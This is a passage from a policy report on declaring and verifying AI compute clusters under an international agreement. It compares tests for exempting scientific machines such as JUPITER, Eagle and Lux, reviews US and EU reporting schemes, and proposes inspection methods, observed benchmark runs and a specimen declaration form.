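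Even entirely public machines now do some of the same work as commercial clusters. Lockwood (2026) reports in *SC'26 recap* that many scientific computing centres have started offering their users AI models as a service, faster than he had expected. Users have also brought in AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex, often before the centres were ready for them. Most people would still call running a language model for a few hundred physicists science, but the chips do the same work as they would at an AI company.

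### Testing the line on Eagle, CHIE-4 and Lux

If scientific machines get an exemption or a right of replacement, both sides must be able to tell which machines qualify. The most obvious test is ownership, which is easy to check. It classes Eagle and CHIE-4 as commercial and Lux as scientific, provided the department owns Lux. It also excludes Eni's two machines, which would be a mistake if engineering counts as science.

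A treaty might also base exemptions on hardware, since an inspector can identify a chip without knowing who uses it. It might exempt machines whose AI throughput is below some multiple of their FP64 peak. El Capitan's AI throughput is 16 times its FP64 peak, and JUPITER Booster's is 19 times.

| Test | Eagle | CHIE-4 | Lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Microsoft | SoftBank | Department of Energy, with an unclear role for Oracle |
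| AI throughput ÷ FP64 peak | 17 | 61 | About 32 |
| Scientific by ownership? | No | No | Probably |
| Scientific by hardware, if the limit is 25? | Yes | No | No |

The hardware test misclassifies two of the three systems. Eagle passes because its H100s are almost the same as the accelerators in JUPITER Booster, and Lux fails because AMD's newer MI355X is better suited to AI. If the limit were raised to 35, Lux would pass, but so would Eagle. The limit would also have to rise with every generation of chips, since the multiple for NVIDIA's Rubin is 121. A laboratory that replaced its old chips could lose its exemption without changing its research.

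A test based on use comes closest to what the parties care about, but it's the hardest to apply. Microsoft may rent part of Eagle to university teams, and the share it rents could change every week. Owners would have to disclose records of their customers' work, and an inspector would have to trust those records or find a way to check them.

Some monitoring is possible. Lockwood describes a Harvard study by Zheng and colleagues that distinguished AI agents from human users by recording the programs running on a supercomputer's login nodes five times a second. The agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did. But users only prepare their jobs on the login nodes, then run them on the main machine. Telling a climate simulation from an AI training run there is a different problem, and a user who wanted to conceal one would try to make it look like the other.

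It might be more practical to classify systems by who controls their schedules. A system would count as scientific if a research body, or a company using it for its own engineering, decided who could run jobs and did not sell time to AI developers. Eagle is commercial by this test because Microsoft sells access to it, and CHIE-4 is too if SoftBank uses it to build or sell AI services. Eni's machines count as scientific as long as the company keeps them for its own engineering, and Lux does if the department allocates all of its time.

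For a shared machine such as Solstice, the rule could exempt only the chips that the laboratory controls, and only if they are in a physically separate section with their own network. Otherwise an operator could move AI work onto the exempt chips whenever no inspector was there. The separation would inconvenience the laboratories, because sharing a machine is more efficient when each partner can use the other's idle chips.

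Some cases will still be disputed, so collecting the two groups in separate declarations with separate deadlines would be risky. The owner of a mixed cluster could leave it out of both and later say it had expected the other side of the business to report it. A single declaration covering every machine above the threshold, with a column for its category, would avoid this, because the parties would record a machine's existence and size even if they disagreed about its category.

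The exemption would also need a national ceiling, as in the nuclear safeguards. If Solstice's 100,000 chips match the B200, they equal about 227,000 H100s, more than the ten fastest machines on the TOP500 combined. Without a ceiling, a government could more than double the AI throughput of its exempt computers by persuading the other governments to accept Solstice as a scientific machine.

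## Turning the list into a declaration that can be checked

A registrar can use the TOP500 to write a first draft of the scientific part of a declaration. The registrar fixes a date and a threshold, fills in a form for each listed machine and sends the forms to the government concerned, which corrects them and adds any missing machines. The registrar then compares the result with chip sales and electricity records, and inspectors visit some of the sites. The government reports later changes.

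### The date and the threshold

The declaration needs a date for the count, most simply the day the agreement enters into force, and a cut-off date for evidence. A TOP500 entry is unaffected by treaty motives only if its owner submitted it before anyone expected it to have legal effect. The registrar should therefore rely on the last edition published before the negotiations became public, which would be the November 2026 edition if talks began publicly in spring 2027. Later editions should be treated as statements by interested parties.

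The parties can choose from a wide range of thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found three that set a computing speed above which licensing or monitoring begins. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100s. The other two proposals set it at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s in FP16. With a threshold of 100 H100s, Paderborn would have to declare Otus, which has 108 H100s, but Toulouse would not have to declare KAIROS, which has 64 GH200s. With a threshold of 1,000, even Capella, which ranked 88th in June, would be exempt.

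A low threshold gives a fuller inventory but is harder to enforce, because small systems are easier to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling. For scientific machines, a low threshold adds little work, because most of their owners have already published more than the form would require. The parties could require declarations for systems of 16 H100-equivalents or more and still have inspectors concentrate on sites above 1,000.

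### The pre-filled form

A pre-filled form makes it harder to leave a machine out quietly. A government that wants to omit a listed computer has to strike it out and give a reason, such as that the owner scrapped or sold it. The registrar can check most of these reasons. A sale, for example, should produce a matching line in the buyer's declaration.

Pre-filling the forms has two drawbacks. Busy officials tend to confirm whatever is already on a form. If LineShine's form arrived with 45,360 processors on it, the centre in Shenzhen could tick the box, and nobody would learn whether the 872 extra nodes in its designer's diagram exist. Pre-filled forms also show a government what the registrar knows, so a government that wanted to cheat could declare only those machines and hide the rest.

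The registrar can avoid most of this by copying only the TOP500's own fields, which are already public, and leaving the chip count blank. It should keep its own estimates, and any list of suspected machines such as OceanLight, private until the government has replied. If the government's chip count then matches the registrar's estimate, the agreement is real evidence.

### What reporting laws already collect

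The United States briefly made it compulsory to report large clusters. Section 4.2 of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *EO 14110* (2024), told the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement covered clusters in a single data centre with network links above 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

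That threshold is far too high for an inventory of science:

10²⁰ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The order didn't name a number format, and in FP8 about half as many H100s would be enough. In FP16, none of the ten leading machines on the TOP500 reaches the threshold. Aurora comes closest, with about 53 exaflops.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed detailed rules (Federal Register, 2024). Owners would have had to notify BIS every quarter of clusters they had or planned to acquire within six months. They would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions and 14 days to supply anything missing from their answers. An owner with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven further quarters, which is a sensible check on a claim that a cluster has gone. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds for clusters or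 AI models. Its definition of a company included universities and research centres, so scientific machines would have avoided reporting only because they were too small.

The proposal excluded sparsity and dropped the condition that the cluster be in a single data centre, which would have stopped owners from avoiding the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings. It also raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second, which would have been awkward to apply. JUPITER Booster, for example, has four links of 200 gigabits a second to each node, so it exceeds the threshold only if the links are counted together. Another weakness was that the topics BIS listed for its follow-up questions mostly concerned AI models, and none mentioned a cluster's location or computing power, although BIS could have added these.

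President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), before BIS finalized the rule. The proposed rule got its legal authority from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the revocation didn't change, so a later president could restore the duty. But a government that has promised other countries a declaration would do better to put the duty in a statute, which one person can't revoke.

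The European Union's scheme, based on the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), is in force and covers much smaller sites. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power demand must send information and performance indicators to a European database, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *data centres eu consults on regulation for rating sustainability*. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due by 15 May each year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts delegated act to assess sustainability of data centres* (2024).

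Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 500 kilowatts corresponds to roughly 500 of them. Capella, with 576 H100s, averaged 445 kilowatts on HPL and would be near the limit if it were alone in its building. But the EU measures the whole data centre and counts a web server's electricity the same as an AI chip's, so its database could help a registrar find a building but wouldn't show the building's AI throughput. The database covers JUPITER in Germany but not Alps, since Switzerland isn't in the EU.

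The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission proposed to rate these data centres and display the first labels in 2027. A March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), bases the energy grade on power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The best grade requires a ratio of 1.15 or less. The ratio can be the same for a small site and a large one, but a registrar who also had the electricity bill could use it to estimate how much power the computing equipment draws. For example, if a site draws 20 megawatts and has a ratio of 1.15, its computing equipment draws about 17.4 megawatts.

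Members of the US Congress introduced two narrower bills in autumn 2026. One would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The other, the Data Center Oversight Act, would require operators to disclose who owns a site and how much energy and water it uses. Edwards's *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (2026) reports that the government would publish the data for proposed and existing sites, and could fine companies up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

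| Scheme | Threshold | Approximate size in H100s | What it adds to a TOP500 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and proposed rule (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations a second | 101,000 | AI computing power, plans for the next six months |
| EU data-centre scheme (in force) | 500 kilowatts | 500 | Installed power of the whole site, yearly energy and water figures |
| US footprint bill (proposed) | 50 megawatts | 50,000 | Yearly environmental footprint |

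An agreement on AI chips would most need a count of chips or a list of serial numbers, and none of these schemes is built around either.

### Who should declare, and to whom

The operator knows what is in the building and the owner knows what it paid for, but only the government has signed the treaty. The American rule would have placed the duty to report on whoever had the cluster, including the foreign branches of American companies. The EU places it on operators of sites in its territory. Assigning the duty by territory works better for a declaration that inspectors will check, because the host government controls access to the building. Under the American approach, two governments could both report the same machine, or each could leave it to the other.

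So the government should make the declaration, and its domestic law should require the operator to fill in the form and the owner to sign it. JUPITER's operator and owner are probably different bodies. Its TOP500 entry lists the customer as "EuroHPC/FZJ", naming both the European programme that bought the machine and the research centre that runs it. Two signatures would also make a false form riskier, since a second organisation would have to agree to it.

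Whether to publish is a harder choice. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, as Jones did when he counted 124 duplicates on the 2018 list, but it also lets thieves and hostile armies find out where the chips are. BIS would have kept everything it received confidential. The EU requires data centres to publish some information themselves but keeps the figures in its own database in aggregated form, according to a draft regulation by the European Commission (2026).

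In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider declaring who owns chips much less sensitive than declaring what the chips do, because a declaration of use could expose a company's models and algorithms. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each machine's name, operator, town and size, and to share its serial numbers, floor plans and electrical details only with the other parties and the inspectors. For most scientific machines, the published part would contain little new information. Classified machines could appear only in the confidential part.

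The TOP500's compilers could help at the start but shouldn't certify anything. Prometeus, the private company that operates the list, can remove an entry without giving a reason, and no government would accept a company having that power over its treaty rights. Certification would also expose the company to pressure from governments and lawsuits from laboratories. Owners who now submit results for prestige would also start to think about quotas.

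The compilers do hold records that a registrar would want. Under their rules, they check a sample of "the first 500 systems of our database", which implies that the database includes slower machines that never made the list (TOP500). Dongarra also collects the HPL results directly from the sites. If the submitters agreed, the compilers could give the registrar both sets of records once, along with the names of the people who filled in the forms, and continue publishing their ranking as before.

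### How incentives change once an entry has legal effect

Owners now gain from a high rank and lose nothing by staying off the list. A treaty would give the reported figures a monetary value. If it allowed Jülich to replace JUPITER's chips like for like, overstating the machine by a tenth would entitle Jülich to about 2,350 extra H100-equivalents. These would be worth some $73 million at mid-2025 prices, and probably more under a cap, because chips would be scarce. Lenovo's many near-identical entries show what a company may do for market share alone, even without breaking the rules.

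Other provisions would push the figures down. A government close to its national limit gains by leaving chips out. A laboratory that fears sanctions may prefer to say nothing, which is a plausible reason for OceanLight's absence. The checks therefore have to fit the provision:

| Provision | Temptation | Checks most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption or replacement right for existing machines | Overstate the number of chips | Physical count, purchase invoices, benchmark run under observation |
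| Limit on total stock | Leave out chips or whole sites | Suppliers' sales records, electricity records, tips from staff |
| Sanctions on particular users | Hide the owner or stay silent | Shipping and financial records, national intelligence |
| Exemption for science only | Call a commercial cluster scientific | Records of who allocates computing time, interviews with users |

The parties could also use one figure for every purpose, so that the temptation to overstate it for one purpose offsets the temptation to understate it for another. If a laboratory claims 25,000 chips for its replacement right, the same 25,000 should count towards its country's ceiling. A government near the ceiling would then have a reason to stop its laboratories from exaggerating. This wouldn't restrain a government well below its ceiling, so inspectors should look hardest for overstatement in those countries.

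The penalty rules need to encourage governments to report chips they left out of their first declaration. A government could have some months to correct that declaration without penalty, after which any undeclared chips would permanently lose their exemption. Without a grace period, an official who found a forgotten cluster in the second month would be tempted to keep quiet about it.

### Comparing the declaration with sales and electricity

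Sales records are the best way to detect undeclared chips because suppliers keep them for their own reasons. As in nuclear accounting, the chips a country has received, minus those it has exported or destroyed, should equal the number it declares. The count has to include both companies and laboratories, or the government could claim that chips missing from one group were in the other.

Few firms would have to show their records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they use. Each chip model contains a known amount of this memory, so the memory makers' sales would set an upper limit on how many chips the designers could have sold.

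The records won't account for every chip at first. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips worldwide to have no known owner even after further tracing, roughly forty times the number in JUPITER. They also point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory, inspectors have to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement starts. The number of unaccounted-for chips would then shrink as old chips wore out. Sales records also work poorly for countries that make their own chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways around customs data. LineShine's Chinese-designed LX2 processors would probably not appear in any Western supplier's records.

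Electricity records are better for testing a declared site than for finding an undeclared one. JUPITER averaged 15.8 megawatts on HPL, or about 670 watts per chip, and might peak at around 24 megawatts. If the utility had delivered 40 megawatts to the same building, Jülich would have to explain what else was using power there. But a steady load of 10 megawatts somewhere on the grid could have many sources. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, and 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone.

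### Proposals for checking declared sites

Wasil and colleagues describe ten ways to verify an AI agreement. Governments can use five of them, including satellite images and financial intelligence, without the suspect's permission. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two depend on chips that report their own location or misuse.

Inspectors in a data centre would compare the chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, check that the total speed is within the limit and that only approved models are in use, and look for signs of tampering. They would also read the chips' activity logs, examine records of large training runs and test the site's security. A baseline declaration needs only the first few of these checks, which helps because most chips already in use lack logs that an inspector could trust.

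Counting identifiers need not take long. The site's software can list every serial number in minutes, but the site controls that software, so inspectors should also open some servers and read the labels. If 5 percent of the declared chips were missing, checking 59 at random would reveal at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes barely depend on the size of the machine, so JUPITER would need hardly more checks than a cluster a tenth as large.

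The sample can't reveal extra chips. Wasil and colleagues name concealed hardware and doctored logs as the obvious ways to defeat an inspection. A site could also borrow chips for the day to support an inflated claim. Inspectors can counter this by banning the movement of chips during the count, visiting several sites at once, and using seals like those the IAEA puts on nuclear material.

Baker and colleagues are more concerned with what the chips do. They divide the work into four tasks, and a cheat needs to defeat only the weakest:

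1. Check that declared computing work happened as described.
2. Check that this work follows the rules.
3. Check that declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
4. Check that there are no hidden clusters.

A baseline declaration depends mainly on the fourth. The other three become important if scientific machines keep an exemption based on their use, because someone must then confirm that a workload declared as a climate model was one.

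There are six proposed ways to do this, largely independent of each other: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each could in principle cover all four tasks. Without more research, a determined government could get around the first three. The methods based on people could start almost at once, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

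That last point favours scientific machines. A university computer may have thousands of users from many countries, and some of them would probably notice if training a large AI model stopped their jobs from running for months. A weapons laboratory has fewer users, all with security clearances. For existing machines, external sensors look most practical because engineers could add them to chips that lack suitable security features. But Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for activity that occupies thousands of chips for months, so they offer much less help with a cluster of 73 H100s.

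They also warn that two violations can each stay under the threshold but together exceed it, for example a small hidden cluster and some unreported work on a declared one. They propose setting each threshold at half the amount that worries the parties.

### Benchmark runs under observation

Inspectors could also ask a site to run HPL or HPL-MxP while they watch. No machine can beat its theoretical peak, so the result gives a minimum size:

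minimum number of chips = observed speed ÷ peak speed of one chip

The table applies this to published results, as if inspectors had watched the runs. The HPL-MxP minimum assumes that the machine worked in FP16, and would be about half as large if the machine used FP8.

| Machine | Chips implied by the TOP500 entry | Minimum from HPL | Minimum from HPL-MxP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER Booster | 23,536 | 14,900 (63%) | 8,000 (34%) |
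| CHIE-4 | 4,088 | 3,660 (90%) | 1,470 (36%) |
| Fugaku | 158,976 | 131,000 (82%) | 148,000 (93%) |

JUPITER's HPL minimum uses NVIDIA's figure of 67 teraflops per chip. Its listed Rpeak implies only 52, which would raise the minimum to 19,200 chips. Inspectors should use the higher speed, because the lower one could produce a minimum above the number of chips the site actually has. HPL gives the better minimum for the two NVIDIA machines, but it would be nearly useless for a cluster of B300s because their FP64 units are weak.

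The run does not set an upper limit on a site's computing capacity. A site that wants to look small can switch off some racks, slow its chips down or choose a small problem, and the run will accurately measure less capacity than the site has. An observed run can therefore detect only overstatement. If inspectors suspect understatement, it would be more useful to switch off the declared machine and read the building's electricity meter. The remaining power draw has to match the site's cooling, storage and other declared equipment.

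The main weakness of the TOP500's own procedure is that the site times itself, and having inspectors watch the run would remove it. The inspectors would choose the problem size and the starting number for the random matrix just before the run, so the site couldn't prepare an answer in advance. They could then check the solution on a laptop. JUPITER's solution would have 22.5 million numbers, or about 180 megabytes, and testing one equation takes 22.5 million multiplications. A wrong solution would fail nearly every equation they tried.

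A correct answer doesn't prove that the machine used 64-bit arithmetic, since it could have solved the problem in low precision and then refined the result. The inspectors would have to supply the program themselves or accept the weaker minimum based on FP16 speed. They would also have to check that no cable connected the machine to a second one. JUPITER's published run took about two hours, and losing that much time seems acceptable once, at the start of an agreement. For routine visits, a run on a few hundred randomly chosen chips would show whether those chips work at the expected speed without stopping everyone's research.

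### Keeping the declaration current

The EU's yearly reports would be too infrequent for chips, which an owner can move in a day. BIS's quarterly reports, which include plans for the following six months, are closer to what an agreement needs. A government could report any change above the threshold within 30 days, give notice of new machines before the chips arrive, and restate the whole declaration once a year.

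Repairs need a lighter reporting rule. Accelerators in large machines fail regularly, and reporting every replacement would make the important changes hard to find. The operator could keep a log of serial numbers on site for inspectors to read, and report only changes in the total number of accelerators.

Some discrepancies will have innocent causes. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and then a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. For a scientific machine, the request for clarification should settle most cases, since the usual explanation will be a clerical error or a rack that was out of order.

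### A specimen form for JUPITER Booster

The form below is the registrar's working copy for JUPITER Booster. The listed values come from the June 2026 data file by Meuer and colleagues. The copy sent to the German government would leave out the values the registrar calculated.

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reference numbers | TOP500 system 180357, site 51016 | List |
| Machine | JUPITER Booster, a BullSequana XH3000 made by Bull | List |
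| Legal owner | Probably EuroHPC | Partly the list, government to confirm |
| Operator | Forschungszentrum Jülich | List |
| Location | Jülich, Germany | List |
| Coordinates and site plan | | Government |
| AI chips in the HPL run | 23,536 GH200 | Calculated from 4,801,344 listed cores |
| Other AI chips on site, including spares | | Government |
| Serial numbers | | Government |
| AI throughput | 23.3 exaflops in dense FP16, or 23,500 H100-equivalents | Calculated |
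| FP64 peak | 1,226 petaflops | List |
| HPL speed | 1,000 petaflops | List |
| Network | InfiniBand NDR200, four links per node | List |
| Average power on HPL | 15.8 megawatts | List |
| Capacity of the electrical connection | | Government |
| Year of installation or last major upgrade | 2025 | List |
| Category | Research | Partly the list, government to add who allocates computing time |
| Date of the count | | Government |
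| Planned changes | | Government |

Nine of the declaration's 19 lines come straight from the list, and six are blank. The most important blank is the number of other chips on site. If JUPITER's HPL run left out the same share of nodes as Summit's did, Jülich has about 1,360 more GH200s than the entry implies, which is 85 times the draft treaty's threshold. The name "Booster" is another reason to ask about other chips, because it suggests that the machine has a second part.

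The form for Alps would have the same nine lines filled in. Its listed core count implies 10,400 GH200s, and its average power is 7.1 megawatts. Eagle's form would start with fewer lines filled in, because Microsoft's entry gives neither a town nor a power figure. An inspector would have to ask the company which building to visit.
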